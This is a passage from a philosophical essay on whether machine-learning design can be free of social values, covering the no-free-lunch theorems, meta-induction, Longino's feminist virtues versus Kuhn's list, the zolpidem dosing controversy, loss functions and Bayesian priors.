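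The weaker theorem does not imply that all algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of yes-or-no events. For every method he considers, another succeeds wherever the first does and in some further cases too, so some methods are better than others but none is best.

### Dotan's three steps

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, starts from the stronger theorem, with its equal weights. The argument runs as follows:

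1. Accuracy cannot choose between hypotheses. If we assume nothing about a problem except that our hypothesis must fit the data so far, all hypotheses are equally likely to be accurate about new cases.
2. Other epistemic values cannot choose either. Scientists prize simplicity, for instance, because they expect simple theories to be accurate. If accuracy favours no hypothesis, they need some other justification for using simplicity.
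3. Non-epistemic values are the natural supplement.

Since both rules average 1.5, an engineer who prefers rule A because it is simpler would have to explain what is good about simplicity. But if an engineer prefers rule B because it deletes fewer messages and she hates to lose wanted ones, her reason does not depend on which rule is more accurate.

Dotan wants a theorem because other arguments for values in science depend on circumstances. In the 2018 conference abstract *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan observes that many of them use examples from practical or politically loaded fields, such as social science and environmental studies. A defender of the value-free ideal can therefore answer that physics is different, or that more careful scientists would have kept their values out. An argument from a theorem, if it works, applies to every subject and even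 to a reasoner with unlimited memory and no prejudices, such as the superhuman engineer in Johnson's question.

Dotan also holds that the challenge is distinct from Hume's problem and from other forms of underdetermination. Sterkenburg disagrees and sees the theorems as a more precise statement of the familiar point that data alone do not settle a conclusion. Who is right depends largely on the equal weights, which the stronger theorem adds to that point.

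### Equal weights are an assumption too

Dotan and Wolpert both connect equal weights with making no assumptions, but the weights depend on how someone describes the problem. Rushing (2022), whom Sterkenburg cites among the critics, shows this with a story about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres.

A customer asks the factory's data scientist how likely it is that a cube's side measures at most 1 centimetre. She weights the two possible answers equally, so she can expect to be right half the time, and she reports a probability of 0.5. The next customer asks whether the area of a face is at most 1 square centimetre, between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, or between 3 and 4, and she gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. A third customer asks about volume, in eight steps of 1 cubic centimetre, and she gives each step 0.125. But a cube has a side of at most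 1 centimetre exactly when its face is at most 1 square centimetre and its volume at most 1 cubic centimetre, so she has given the same proposition three different probabilities.

She could avoid the contradiction by deciding that length, say, is the right quantity to treat evenly. But that would be an assumption about the cubes, and the equal weights were supposed to express having no assumptions. Rushing concludes that Dotan must either accept incoherent probabilities or stop applying the theorem to the choice of theories.

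The choice of labels also matters for the spam filter, even though its provider has already settled on two. Suppose the provider had instead asked for "not spam" and ten separate types of spam. Equal weights would then give an unfamiliar message a 10/11 probability of being spam, or about 91 per cent, although the user's mail had not changed. The count in the table is still correct, but it does not express pure ignorance about the user.

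The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that equal weights amount to a very strong belief. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". If every sequence of yes-or-no events is equally likely, the events behave like tosses of a fair coin. After a thousand sunrises in a row, the chance of another would still be one half. Someone who believed this would also think there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance that 60 per cent or more of the next thousand events would turn out the same way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report from Schurz's later work that this person would be certain that an endless sequence has no pattern a computer program could reproduce. Unsurprisingly, no algorithm can learn in such a world.

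Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the result doesn't depend on believing in equal weights. We may weight the possible situations unequally, but averaged over all the ways of doing so, every algorithm again performs the same. To favour an algorithm, one has to argue for particular weights that suit it. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this second average assumes equal weights again. If we average over every possible weighting of the table's eight rows, favouring none, each row gets an average weight of 1/8. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same criticism, and add that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He asks users of an algorithm to show that the true weights favour it, but has not justified assuming that true weights exist, let alone that they are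 equal.

Wolpert can fairly reply that the claim that the weights are unequal isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use, but Dotan needs more than this reply provides. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems entail that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. In the table, 1.5 is an average over eight possible users. The actual user corresponds to one row, in which rule A gets a definite number right. To conclude that rules A and B are equally likely to be accurate about this user, one would have to assume that all eight rows are equally likely. That assumption is about people who use e-mail, and it is probably false, since someone who has marked both known kinds of prize message as spam will often mark other messages about prizes too.

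### Learners that take a model as input

The weaker theorem avoids these objections, but it might still seem to leave all learning algorithms without a justification, because each of them fails somewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this impression to the view that learning algorithms are "data-only", meaning that they take in only data and produce a conclusion. They argue that many standard algorithms are model-dependent, meaning that they also need a model as input. A "model" here is the set of rules that the algorithm may choose from, or some other explicit statement of what the user assumes, rather than a trained model.

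The simplest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a set of candidate rules the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The general procedure has no inductive bias until an engineer supplies the candidates.

We can then ask separately whether the candidates suit the subject and whether the procedure makes good use of them. Learning theorists can answer the second question with a proof. If the set of candidates is not too rich and the training cases come independently from the same source as the new ones, then with enough data the procedure will very probably return a rule that is nearly as accurate as the best candidate. This holds whatever the source is like. A procedure that returned the rule with the most errors would have no such guarantee, which is a good reason not to use it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give similar arguments for preferring cross-validation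 to its opposite and for Bayesian learning. People whose starting probabilities express their real beliefs must expect to do better by following the most probable answer than the least probable one.

These guarantees do not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because they only compare the chosen rule with the best candidate. In a patternless world with a great many kinds of message, every rule in a small set would be wrong about half the time. The procedure would still return a rule nearly as good as the best of them, but that rule would be useless.

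Sterkenburg and Grünwald link their proposal to a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. According to Sober, Hume saw that every induction needs some assumption and wrongly concluded that every induction needs the same one, namely that nature is uniform. This is like concluding that because everyone has a mother, one woman is the mother of everyone. If engineers need only local assumptions, about spam or about prisoners, they do not have to prove that the universe as a whole is suited to learning.

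A sceptic can still ask what justifies the local assumption, as with Norton's background facts. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) grants that the theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions, but argues that a structural lesson remains: any procedure for checking whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own. For example, an engineer could use past data to choose between sets of candidate rules, but would still have to decide which sets to compare and how. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this can go on without end, but argue that it gives no reason to distrust empirical risk minimisation in particular, since its user states an assumption at the start.

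### What the weaker theorem leaves of the argument

Even with only the weaker theorem, Dotan can say that demanding accuracy on the data alone does not pick out a hypothesis. Sterkenburg thinks the first step of the argument needs no more than this. The claim is also as general as Dotan wanted, because even a perfect reasoner would need inductive assumptions. The hope that machine learning can draw conclusions without any prior theory, which Andrews calls the "theory-free ideal", fails for the same reason.

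The first problem is the claim that no epistemic consideration other than accuracy can help. Dotan is thinking of general virtues such as simplicity, and asks what could justify them if accuracy cannot. But an engineer can choose candidate rules because of a belief about spam, for example that its senders tend to reuse the same phrases. Sterkenburg finds it unclear what it would mean to reduce such a belief to accuracy, and thinks it more natural to say that a concern for accuracy motivates it. The belief may be false, and someone may ask what supports it, but it is not a moral or political aim.

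The equal weights had ruled out this answer, because giving all eight rows of the table the same weight assumes that what is known about junk mail makes no difference. The weaker theorem does not assume this, so how much the engineer can say depends on how much people know about the subject. Dotan's argument then no longer works for every subject, and that generality was the main reason for basing it on a theorem.

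Even when no relevant facts are available, chance could settle the choice, as it does when engineers pick a random seed. Magnus (2018) calls this the "randomizer reply", in which an undecided scientist might flip a coin. This doesn't refute Dotan, who calls values the natural way to meet the challenge, not the only one. Flipping a coin when one option is far more dangerous than the other also seems to be a moral mistake. But because a coin flip could decide, the step to values needs a premise about how people *ought* to choose in such cases, which no theorem about error rates contains.

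Values are also no better than simplicity at making a learner accurate. Wolpert's theorem covers every way of getting from data to predictions, so a filter designed out of kindness to its users also averages 1.5. Sterkenburg makes the related point that non-epistemic values cannot provide a foundation that justifies induction from scratch either, because if they could, they would have solved Hume's problem. Values can still give a reason to choose one hypothesis over another, but that reason has nothing to do with which one is true.

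That help would be limited in the situation that Dotan's argument starts from. With equal weights, the best policy for the filter for which a lost message is ten times as bad as spam is to call every unfamiliar message "not spam". A non-epistemic value justifies this sensible policy, but the policy would be the same whatever the user had marked, so the filter would not be learning anything. For the data to matter, somebody has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others, and the harm of errors does not show which ones are.

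### Weighting forecasters by their past success

Schurz thinks that one form of induction, meta-induction, can be justified without assuming anything about the world. A meta-inductive method combines the predictions of other forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. The forecasters can be computer programs, scientists or fortune tellers. The aim is to do almost as well as the best of them, without knowing beforehand which one that will be.

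Suppose that every day for 1,000 days, ten forecasters each state the probability of rain for the next day. A forecast's loss is its distance from what happens, so a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't. In one version of the method, every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. After each day the method multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. The method's forecast is the weighted average of the ten. With *η* at 0.136, a forecaster who is completely wrong one day loses about 13 per cent of their weight.

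Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi set out the guarantee for this method in their 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Let *M* be the method's total loss after *n* rounds and *B* the total loss of the best of the *k* forecasters. The proof follows the sum of all the weights:

- The sum starts at *k*. It can never fall below the best forecaster's own weight, which at the end is e^(−*ηB*).
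- A round in which the method has a loss of *m* multiplies the sum by at most e^(−*ηm* + *η*²/8). After *n* rounds the sum is therefore at most *k* × e^(−*ηM* + *nη*²/8).
- Together these give *M* − *B* ≤ (ln *k*)/*η* + *nη*/8. The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *k*/*n*), and then equals √(*n* ln *k*/2).

Dividing by *n* shows that the method's average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most √(ln *k*/(2*n*)). Computer scientists call this difference the average regret. With ten forecasters and 1,000 days, it is at most 0.034. If the best forecaster has an average loss of 0.20, the method's is at most 0.234.

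The proof assumes nothing about the weather, which could even be chosen by a demon who wants the method to fail. It does require that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the loss of an averaged forecast never exceed the average of the separate losses. The method must receive the outcome after every round. Setting *η* requires the number of rounds in advance, and a variant that doesn't need this number has a limit about twice as high. The method must also be free to give intermediate forecasts. If it has to answer yes or no and may not choose at random, the demon can make it wrong every day. Copying whoever is in the lead is not good enough either, as Schurz notes, because the lead can change at the worst moments.

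This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, though it seems at first to contradict it. Suppose every sequence of rainy and dry days is equally likely, and ten forecasters guess independently. The luckiest will be right on about 52.4 per cent of the 1,000 days, while the method's average loss will be about 0.5, which is also every forecaster's expected loss. The method therefore trails the luckiest forecaster by about 0.024, which is within the guarantee. Schurz adds that meta-induction gains an advantage in worlds with lasting patterns, but that weighting all sequences equally gives those worlds a combined probability of zero in the long run.

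### What Wolpert and Schurz still dispute

Wolpert accepts the mathematics and describes the guarantee as one of several "free lunches" that his theorems allow. The theorems equate the average performance of two algorithms, but they don't determine how the results compare case by case. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, explains that one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is much worse in the rest. Meta-induction, by contrast, often does slightly worse than some particular forecaster but avoids being stuck with a terrible one. Wolpert doubts that this is a reason to prefer it. On the usual Bayesian account of rational decisions, people should choose the method with the best expected result given their beliefs, so a guarantee about the largest possible gap is irrelevant.

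He also thinks that the guarantee has little to do with science, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise them after every observation. Considering fewer theories lowers the limit on average regret, to 0.019 for two forecasters, but makes it more likely that none of the theories is any good. Slow revision is a more serious problem. If scientists changed their weights only ten times in 1,000 days, the limit would rise from 0.034 to 0.34.

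Wolpert's last objection is to Schurz's claim that meta-induction is optimal. For any method of this kind, one can construct an "anti" version that favours the least successful candidates, and under some weightings of the possible situations the anti version beats chance while the original does not. Schurz accepts this, but replies that the guarantee covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions are available to the meta-inductor. Once the anti version joins the pool of forecasters, the meta-inductor will approach its success wherever the anti version is the best. This answers the objection, but it makes the optimality relative to a pool, much as the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is relative to a set of candidate rules.

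Within those limits, the guarantee is an epistemic reason to trust a good track record, and it does not assume that nature is uniform. Dotan's argument had seemed to rule out such reasons. If inductive forecasters have beaten fortune tellers so far, the method will give them more weight, and nobody has to show beforehand that induction works. But the guarantee does not show that the best forecaster is any good, or that it will stay the best. It also does not settle which forecasters to consult.

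The proof also doesn't supply the measure of loss. If a spam-filter provider counts losing a legitimate message as ten times as bad as letting spam through, a more cautious filter may be the best forecaster, and the weights will then move towards it. The provider must also find out about its mistakes, which is difficult if it deletes flagged messages before the user sees them.

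## Are simplicity, consistency and other scientific virtues free of social values?

When the facts about spam or prisoners don't settle which method to use, an engineer may still argue that one method is simpler than another, or that its results agree better with what scientists already believe. Neither reason seems to have any moral or political content. The value-free ideal depends on such reasons, but some philosophers deny that anyone can distinguish epistemic from non-epistemic values. Johnson calls this the argument against demarcation and uses it to support the fifth step of the gap argument, that epistemic values cannot fully justify a learner's assumptions.

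### Kuhn's list and Longino's

Thomas Kuhn published the best-known list of epistemic values in 1977. In 1962 he had argued that each scientific tradition, or "paradigm", brings its own standards, and that no neutral standard can show one paradigm to be better than another. The philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that this made the choice between theories "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn wanted to avoid the charge of relativism, and he offered five criteria that do not belong to any one paradigm:

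- Accuracy. The theory's predictions agree with observations and experiments.
- Consistency. The theory does not contradict itself (internal consistency) or the accepted theories in other fields (external consistency).
- Scope. The theory explains more than its inventors designed it to explain, as Newton's laws cover both falling bodies and planets.
- Simplicity. The theory brings order to things that would otherwise seem unconnected. Many philosophers take this to mean that it assumes few kinds of thing or process.
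- Fruitfulness. The theory leads to new findings.

Kuhn thought that these criteria influence scientists' choices without dictating them, since a theory with wide scope may be less accurate in detail. But he considered them objective grounds for choosing, and philosophers came to treat them as qualities that help scientists reach the truth. Defenders of the value-free ideal could then say that scientists should choose theories by such criteria alone. Other philosophers have proposed different lists, but Vacura (2021) observes that they rarely include social or political values.

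The philosopher of science Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, published in 1996, set a second list beside Kuhn's. She had collected its items from feminist writing about science, where they usually appeared one or two at a time:

- Empirical adequacy, which is much the same as Kuhn's accuracy.
- Novelty. The theory departs from accepted theories or explains something that scientists have neglected.
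- Ontological heterogeneity. The theory treats different kinds of thing as equally real and important, and doesn't describe all but one of them as departures from a standard.
- Complexity of interaction. The theory describes several factors that influence each other, not one that controls the rest. Longino's example is the fertilisation of an egg, which textbooks used to describe as something an active sperm does to a passive egg.
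- Applicability to human needs, such as health and food.
- Diffusion of power. People can use the knowledge without expensive equipment or rare expertise.

Longino calls these virtues feminist because research guided by them is more likely to reveal any inequalities between men and women. She does not claim that women naturally think in these ways, and says there is no evidence that they do. She also says that the last two virtues bear more on which theories to work on than on which are plausible. The value-free ideal already lets social aims influence the choice of topics, so the challenge to it has to come from the other virtues.

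### Longino's case against a neutral list

Longino tries to show that Kuhn's list can't simply be called epistemic and hers political by comparing items that conflict. Economists, for example, often treat a household as a single decision-maker whose interests are those of its head. This is simple because the theory needs only one kind of economic actor. A feminist economist might instead describe a household whose members have different interests and unequal power. If both theories fit the data equally well, Longino argues, simplicity could rule out the second only if someone had shown that simpler theories are more likely to be true. A person might believe that the universe is simple, but without grounds for that belief, she writes, "metaphysics and method are operating in the service of politics".

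External consistency conflicts with novelty in a similar way. Longino grants that a new theory ought to agree with accepted theories if they are true. But if those theories have helped to hide the subordination of women, insisting on consistency will keep it hidden. She cites a dispute over the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who gave female primates a central role but kept the framework of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by evolution. Donna Haraway and Susan Sperling objected that this left the framework's assumptions about individual self-interest untouched. Longino adds that feminist primatology was given a hearing partly because it was conservative about basic theory.

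In 1992, Phyllis Rooney questioned the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values and criticised Longino, among others, for relying on it. In a 1990 book, Longino had distinguished the values that belong to science itself from those of the surrounding society, and used simplicity as an example of the first kind. She withdrew that assumption in later papers.

Longino says that Kuhn's virtues are not always harmful, that there can be good reasons to rely on them in a given context, and that simplicity might not have harmful political effects in a society that valued diversity and equality. *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (Longino 1995) concludes only that in *certain* contexts, the sole reasons for preferring one virtue to another are social and political. Johnson needs a stronger claim, because the question is whether a value-free algorithm is possible even in principle.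 A single context in which the accepted theories are well supported, and the engineer prefers consistency for that reason, would be enough to show that this choice can be value-free.

### Asking for a reason behind the reason

Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's work. The first, which Johnson calls the justification argument, concerns the choice between virtues. Applied to an engineer, it runs as follows:

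1. An engineer who prefers one method to another needs a reason, and may appeal to a virtue such as simplicity.
2. A different virtue, such as heterogeneity, would favour a different method.
3. The engineer therefore also needs a reason for following the first virtue and not the second.
4. If that reason is social or political, then non-epistemic values help to justify the choice of method.
5. If the reason is epistemic, a critic can ask why epistemic reasons should decide the matter. Another epistemic reason would either assume what is in question or start a regress.
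6. So epistemic reasons alone never complete the justification.

Johnson's example is the choice between parametric and non-parametric models. A parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable quantities. A straight line that predicts exam marks from hours of study has two, its slope and its starting height, however many students are in the data. A non-parametric model can become more detailed as the data grow. It might predict each student's mark from the marks of the ten most similar students. An engineer may prefer the straight line because it is simpler, or the other model because it leaves more room for differences between students. Johnson expects that anyone defending either choice will eventually mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and that these depend on social and political facts.

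Often the engineer can give a more obvious defence, that the chosen model predicted better in cross-validation. Accuracy is on both lists, so Longino's comparison gives no reason to reject this defence. But many models often perform almost equally well in tests, as they did on the COMPAS data, and the justification argument applies most naturally to those cases.

Even if someone chooses simplicity for social reasons, that does not show that simplicity is itself a social value. A hiker with room for only one book may take a map rather than a guide to edible plants because she has plenty of food. Her food supply explains the choice but has no bearing on whether the map is accurate. Similarly, an engineer might prefer consistency to novelty for political reasons, and consistency could still be a guide to truth. Johnson can accept this, because in the relevant sense of "value-laden", it is enough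 that the choice is made for non-epistemic reasons, whether or not simplicity and consistency are themselves social values.

### Does the regress lead to values?

The fifth step is easier to challenge, because if every reason needs another reason behind it, moral reasons do too. If an engineer chooses the flexible model because it will treat unusual students more fairly, a critic can ask why fairness should decide the matter, and then ask the same about the answer. The regress would show that no choice of method is fully justified, without supporting values in particular. Sterkenburg concluded the same about Hume's problem.

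Johnson acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, saying that the decisive step would be to show that only non-epistemic values can end the regress. Johnson suggests there that justification has to stop somewhere, because scientists eventually have to get on with their work, and that the decision to stop is a practical one. Sterkenburg calls this a natural suggestion but replies that it presupposes a view of justification on which designers cannot avoid actively deciding where to stop.

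A practical reason to stop investigating is also different from a practical reason to accept a conclusion. A detective may stop because the budget has run out, but she still suspects the butler because his fingerprints are on the safe. Johnson could answer that the two kinds of reason are sometimes hard to separate, because a detective should investigate longer when a mistake would send someone to prison. That answer is plausible, but it relies on the error argument because it appeals to the harm of mistakes.

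If epistemic reasons don't settle a choice, it also doesn't follow that values do. Sterkenburg cites Kristen Intemann's *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (2005) for this point. As with Dotan's argument, the step to values needs a further premise, because an engineer could rely on a belief about the subject, pick one of two tied models at random, or pick neither.

Johnson's best reply, I think, would be to stop asking for ultimate justifications and ask what an engineer owes to the people affected.

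If the straight line gets a student's mark badly wrong, she can fairly ask why its simplicity should matter to her. "We picked it at random" is a poor answer if the other model was just as accurate and would have been better for her. This reply is persuasive in many cases, but it makes the argument depend on the case. An engineer with evidence that marks rise steadily with hours of study can give the student a factual reason for using the straight line.

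Another objection is that Kuhn's criteria are not values in the relevant sense. Sterkenburg reports that Eric Winsberg (2024), like Norton, objects to the word "values", which he thinks confuses this debate. Winsberg draws on decision theory, which distinguishes how probable an outcome is from how much someone wants it. An engineer who treats simplicity as a sign of truth is judging what is probable. If that is all simplicity is, then an argument that one "value" cannot be separated from another may depend on using the word in two different senses.

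A new name would not explain why simplicity is a sign of truth, however. Longino mentions that for Bas van Fraassen, agreement with observation is the only one of the usual virtues with epistemic standing. If he is right, people who prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models must do so for a non-epistemic reason, such as convenience. Sterkenburg points out that an engineer can want one kind of simplicity for the sake of accuracy, because the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation requires a limited set of candidate rules. But this doesn't settle which limited set to use, because a model with one prediction for men and one for women is no more complicated than a model with one for the young and one for the old.

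Winsberg holds that judgements of probability differ in principle from judgements of what is desirable, but that nobody can cleanly separate the two in practice. So he does not defend value-free science either.

### Simplicity in an unequal world

Johnson's second argument, the constitutive argument, does not depend on anybody's reasons for choosing a virtue. Johnson says that it may depart from what Longino intended but finds it the most compelling case against the value-free ideal:

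1. Whether an inductive inference is justified depends on what the world is like.
2. The same is true of its virtues. How simple a theory is, or how consistent with accepted views, depends on the setting in which people use it.
3. Social inequality has shaped that setting, including which people others treat as the standard case.
4. In such a setting, someone who follows simplicity therefore also follows the values behind the inequality, knowingly or not.
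5. So nobody can separate the epistemic virtue from the social values in that setting.

Johnson suggests that a preference for simplicity can stand in for a preference for existing patterns of injustice, much as a postcode can stand in for race in a data set. A program that never receives anyone's race may still treat people differently by race, because people of different races often live in different places.

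The main example is the sleeping pill Ambien (zolpidem), which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. In Johnson's account, researchers favoured simplicity and took the male metabolism as the standard case, so for twenty years doctors prescribed women nearly twice as much as they should have. Many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

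The regulator's documents support part of this account. In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to cut the recommended dose of ordinary Ambien for women from 10 to 5 milligrams. FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) explains that in trials with about 250 men and 250 women, roughly 15 per cent of the women and 3 per cent of the men still had more than 50 nanograms of the drug per millilitre of blood eight hours after taking 10 milligrams, which the agency believed could impair driving. But the agency also wanted doctors to consider the 5-milligram dose for men, which Johnson doesn't mention.

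The documents do not show that a preference for simplicity led to the original dose. FDA's *Questions and Answers* attributes the delay to a lack of data, saying that accident reports often omitted when the patient had taken the drug and that the agency had only recently received driving studies linking impairment to particular blood levels. Researchers had also given some attention to sex differences. *Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 1995 analysis that looked for differences in how men's and women's bodies handle zolpidem and found none.

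Zhao and colleagues trace the separate doses to a dispute over Intermezzo, a form of zolpidem for people who wake in the middle of the night. The FDA had twice refused to approve it. In 2011 its maker, Transcept, proposed half the dose for women and won approval without a new study. The lower dose had also worked in men, but Transcept did not propose it for everyone. The FDA then extended separate dosing to other zolpidem products.

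Scientists still disagree about whether women needed a lower dose of zolpidem. In *Zolpidem and Gender*, Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth (2019) found that women cleared the drug from their blood 35 per cent more slowly than men on average, but they found no evidence of impaired driving in either sex eight hours after a 10-milligram dose. They concluded that the evidence did not support the lower dose, which might leave women's insomnia undertreated. Greenblatt and colleagues and the FDA report that body weight does not explain the difference in blood levels, but Zhao and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that the difference shrinks greatly after adjustment for weight. In the Intermezzo data, three of five studies showed a statistically significant difference before the adjustment and none did after it.

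### A value-laden virtue or a false assumption?

Suppose that Johnson's account is right anyway, and that researchers gave everyone the same dose because they assumed that women's bodies handle the drug the way men's do. A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that this assumption was false, that better measurements would have shown this, and that a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have wanted those measurements. On this view, the research was bad science by the ideal's own standards.

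Simplicity is no reason to choose the higher dose either. "Five milligrams for everyone" is as simple as "ten milligrams for everyone". If researchers took men as the standard, they got that idea from somewhere else.

Johnson can use this last point in reply. Because simplicity doesn't determine whom to treat as standard, people have to decide that themselves, and in an unequal society they will tend to pick the group with more power. The resulting mistakes will fall mostly on everyone else. It is also easier to call an assumption false after twenty years of data than when someone has to choose a dose. This is a good reason to be suspicious of simple theories about people. But the problem here is the assumption about who is standard, which researchers can test. Testing may also show that sex is the wrong distinction. The FDA reports that among elderly patients, blood levels do not differ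 by sex.

The constitutive argument also seems to concern causes and effects more than reasons. If an engineer prefers a simple model for its accuracy and the model happens to preserve an injustice, a social value has influenced the result without being the reason for the choice. By the standard used for the payroll program, that is not enough to make the choice value-laden. Johnson replies that a program that reproduces unjust patterns may predict better than one that ignores them, because the patterns are real. An engineer who knows this has to decide whether to reproduce them, and the program's greater accuracy doesn't settle whether accuracy should come first. This reply leads back to the justification argument, which does concern reasons.

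### What counts as the most accurate model?

Johnson's other machine-learning example is the loss function. Errors can be bad in many ways, and Johnson argues that a loss function takes on the social values of whichever losses it represents.

An invented drug shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose an engineer has data on 90 men, who all have a blood level of 20 the morning after taking the drug, and 10 women, who all have a level of 40. The engineer wants the simplest possible model, a single number that predicts everyone's level. The best number depends on how errors count:

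| How errors count | Best single prediction | Error for each man | Error for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their size | 20 | none | 20 too low |
| By the square of their size | 22 | 2 too high | 18 too low |
| By the square of their size, with men and women weighted equally as groups | 30 | 10 too high | 10 too low |
| By their size, but ten times as much if the prediction is too low | 40 | 20 too high | none |

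Each of the four predictions is the most accurate by some measure. An engineer who worries about drowsy drivers has a non-epistemic reason to choose the last, because a prediction that is too low may lead someone to drive who should have stayed at home.

A model that predicts 20 for men and 40 for women would make no errors, so it would be best by every measure. In this example, a fact about the two groups removes the need to choose between loss functions. Real groups overlap, and models make mistakes even when they use all the available facts, so the choice usually remains.

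If the loss function is part of the problem, as Sterkenburg holds, the table describes four different problems. Johnson could accept this and still point out that accuracy, the only virtue on both Kuhn's list and Longino's, is not fully defined until someone chooses one of those problems.

Karaca (2021), whom Sterkenburg discusses, thinks that social values enter mainly through loss functions that weight some errors more than others, and that loss functions that weight all errors equally serve only to maximise accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that epistemic considerations do not require equal weighting either. The second row of the table supports this reply. It applies the same formula to every patient, but its error for each woman is nine times its error for each man because the data include nine times as many men.

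## Can a learner's assumptions rest on evidence and theory alone?

Engineers tend to defend a design by citing a theorem or something they know about the subject, and rarely by saying they value simplicity or consistency. Sterkenburg thinks the argument from induction leaves out these reasons. To look for them, he uses the earlier distinction between a general rule for learning and the assumptions about the subject that an engineer adds to it.

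According to Sterkenburg, the general rule can have an epistemic justification, an argument that holds for any subject. The assumptions can't, because no assumption is right for every subject, but they can have an epistemic motivation, which means that the engineer builds them in because she believes they are true. Sterkenburg looks for both in the philosophers' standard account of rational belief, then in the theory of classification, and finally in an early program for reading postcodes.

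### Two chemists and a new salt

On the Bayesian account, a person starts by giving each hypothesis a probability, called the prior. On learning evidence *E*, she replaces the prior probability of a hypothesis *H* with

p(*H* | *E*) = p(*E* | *H*) × p(*H*) / p(*E*).

Here p(*E* | *H*) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and p(*E*) is how probable she thought the evidence was overall. The formula is the general rule, and the prior contains the assumptions about the subject.

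Sterkenburg adapts an example from Norton. A chemist finds that a sample of a new salt has crystals of form B, and wants to know whether all samples do. Haüy's principle in mineralogy is that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. To put numbers to the example, suppose there are seven possible forms. If the principle holds for this salt, all samples share one form, and if it doesn't, each sample takes one at random. The chemist gives the principle a probability of 90 per cent, but a doubtful colleague gives it only 10. The table shows the probability each assigns to all samples having form B.

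| Samples seen, all of form B | Chemist | Doubtful colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 44% |
| 3 | over 99% | 84% |
| 4 | over 99% | 97% |

The first sample had one chance in seven of being form B whether or not the principle is true, so it does not test the principle. It only rules out the six other forms that a uniform salt could have had. So after one sample the two chemists disagree only because their priors differ, and after four they nearly agree.

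With a neutral prior, a learner's conclusions would depend on the evidence alone, but nobody has found such a prior. A chemist who thought every sequence of crystal forms equally likely could learn nothing about the next sample from earlier ones, as in Schurz's example of the sunrises. Starting with a 50 per cent probability for Haüy's principle would also be a claim about salts. Sterkenburg takes it to be generally accepted that every prior contains restrictive assumptions.

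However, the first chemist's prior need not express any moral or political aim, because she bases it on what mineralogists have found. Sterkenburg adds that such a belief is not obviously a "canon" of the same kind as simplicity, so Johnson's argument against demarcation needs a further step before it applies.

Philosophers defend the general rule in several ways, one of which uses bets. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and that no rain is also 60 per cent likely. She should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back exactly £1. Only people whose beliefs obey the laws of probability are safe from such sure losses, and philosophers give similar arguments for updating by Bayes's rule. Critics object that losing money is a practical problem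 rather than an epistemic one.

A newer defence appeals to accuracy. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each belief's distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add the results. Her two beliefs total 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or not. If she moved both to 50 per cent, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so she would be more accurate either way. But if she added up the plain distances, both pairs of beliefs would score 1, and neither would be more accurate. Sterkenburg mentions critics who conclude that the choice of an accuracy measure brings a practical element back in.

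Practical reasons also affect the assumptions. Hardly anyone can write down everything they believe about a subject as a prior, and a computer might take too long to work with the result. Engineers therefore usually pick from a few standard families of priors. They may also treat some differences as irrelevant to keep the problem manageable. A chemist might ignore the order in which she examined her samples both because this saves work and because she has no reason to think the order matters. Sterkenburg finds it most natural to say that such choices have both practical and epistemic motives.

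### How many examples a list of rules requires

Most classifiers are not Bayesian. Their basic general rule is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training examples. Its guarantee requires enough examples, and for a finite set of candidates Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives a number that is always enough:

*m* = 2 ln(2|*H*|/*δ*) / *ε*².

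Here |*H*| is the number of candidates, *ε* is how much worse than the best candidate the pick may be, and *δ* is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. The proof is short:

- For any single candidate, the chance that its error rate on the *m* examples is more than *ε*/2 away from its true error rate is at most 2e^(−*mε*²/2). Large opinion polls are rarely far out for the same reason.
- The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most |*H*| times as large, which comes to *δ* for the *m* given above.
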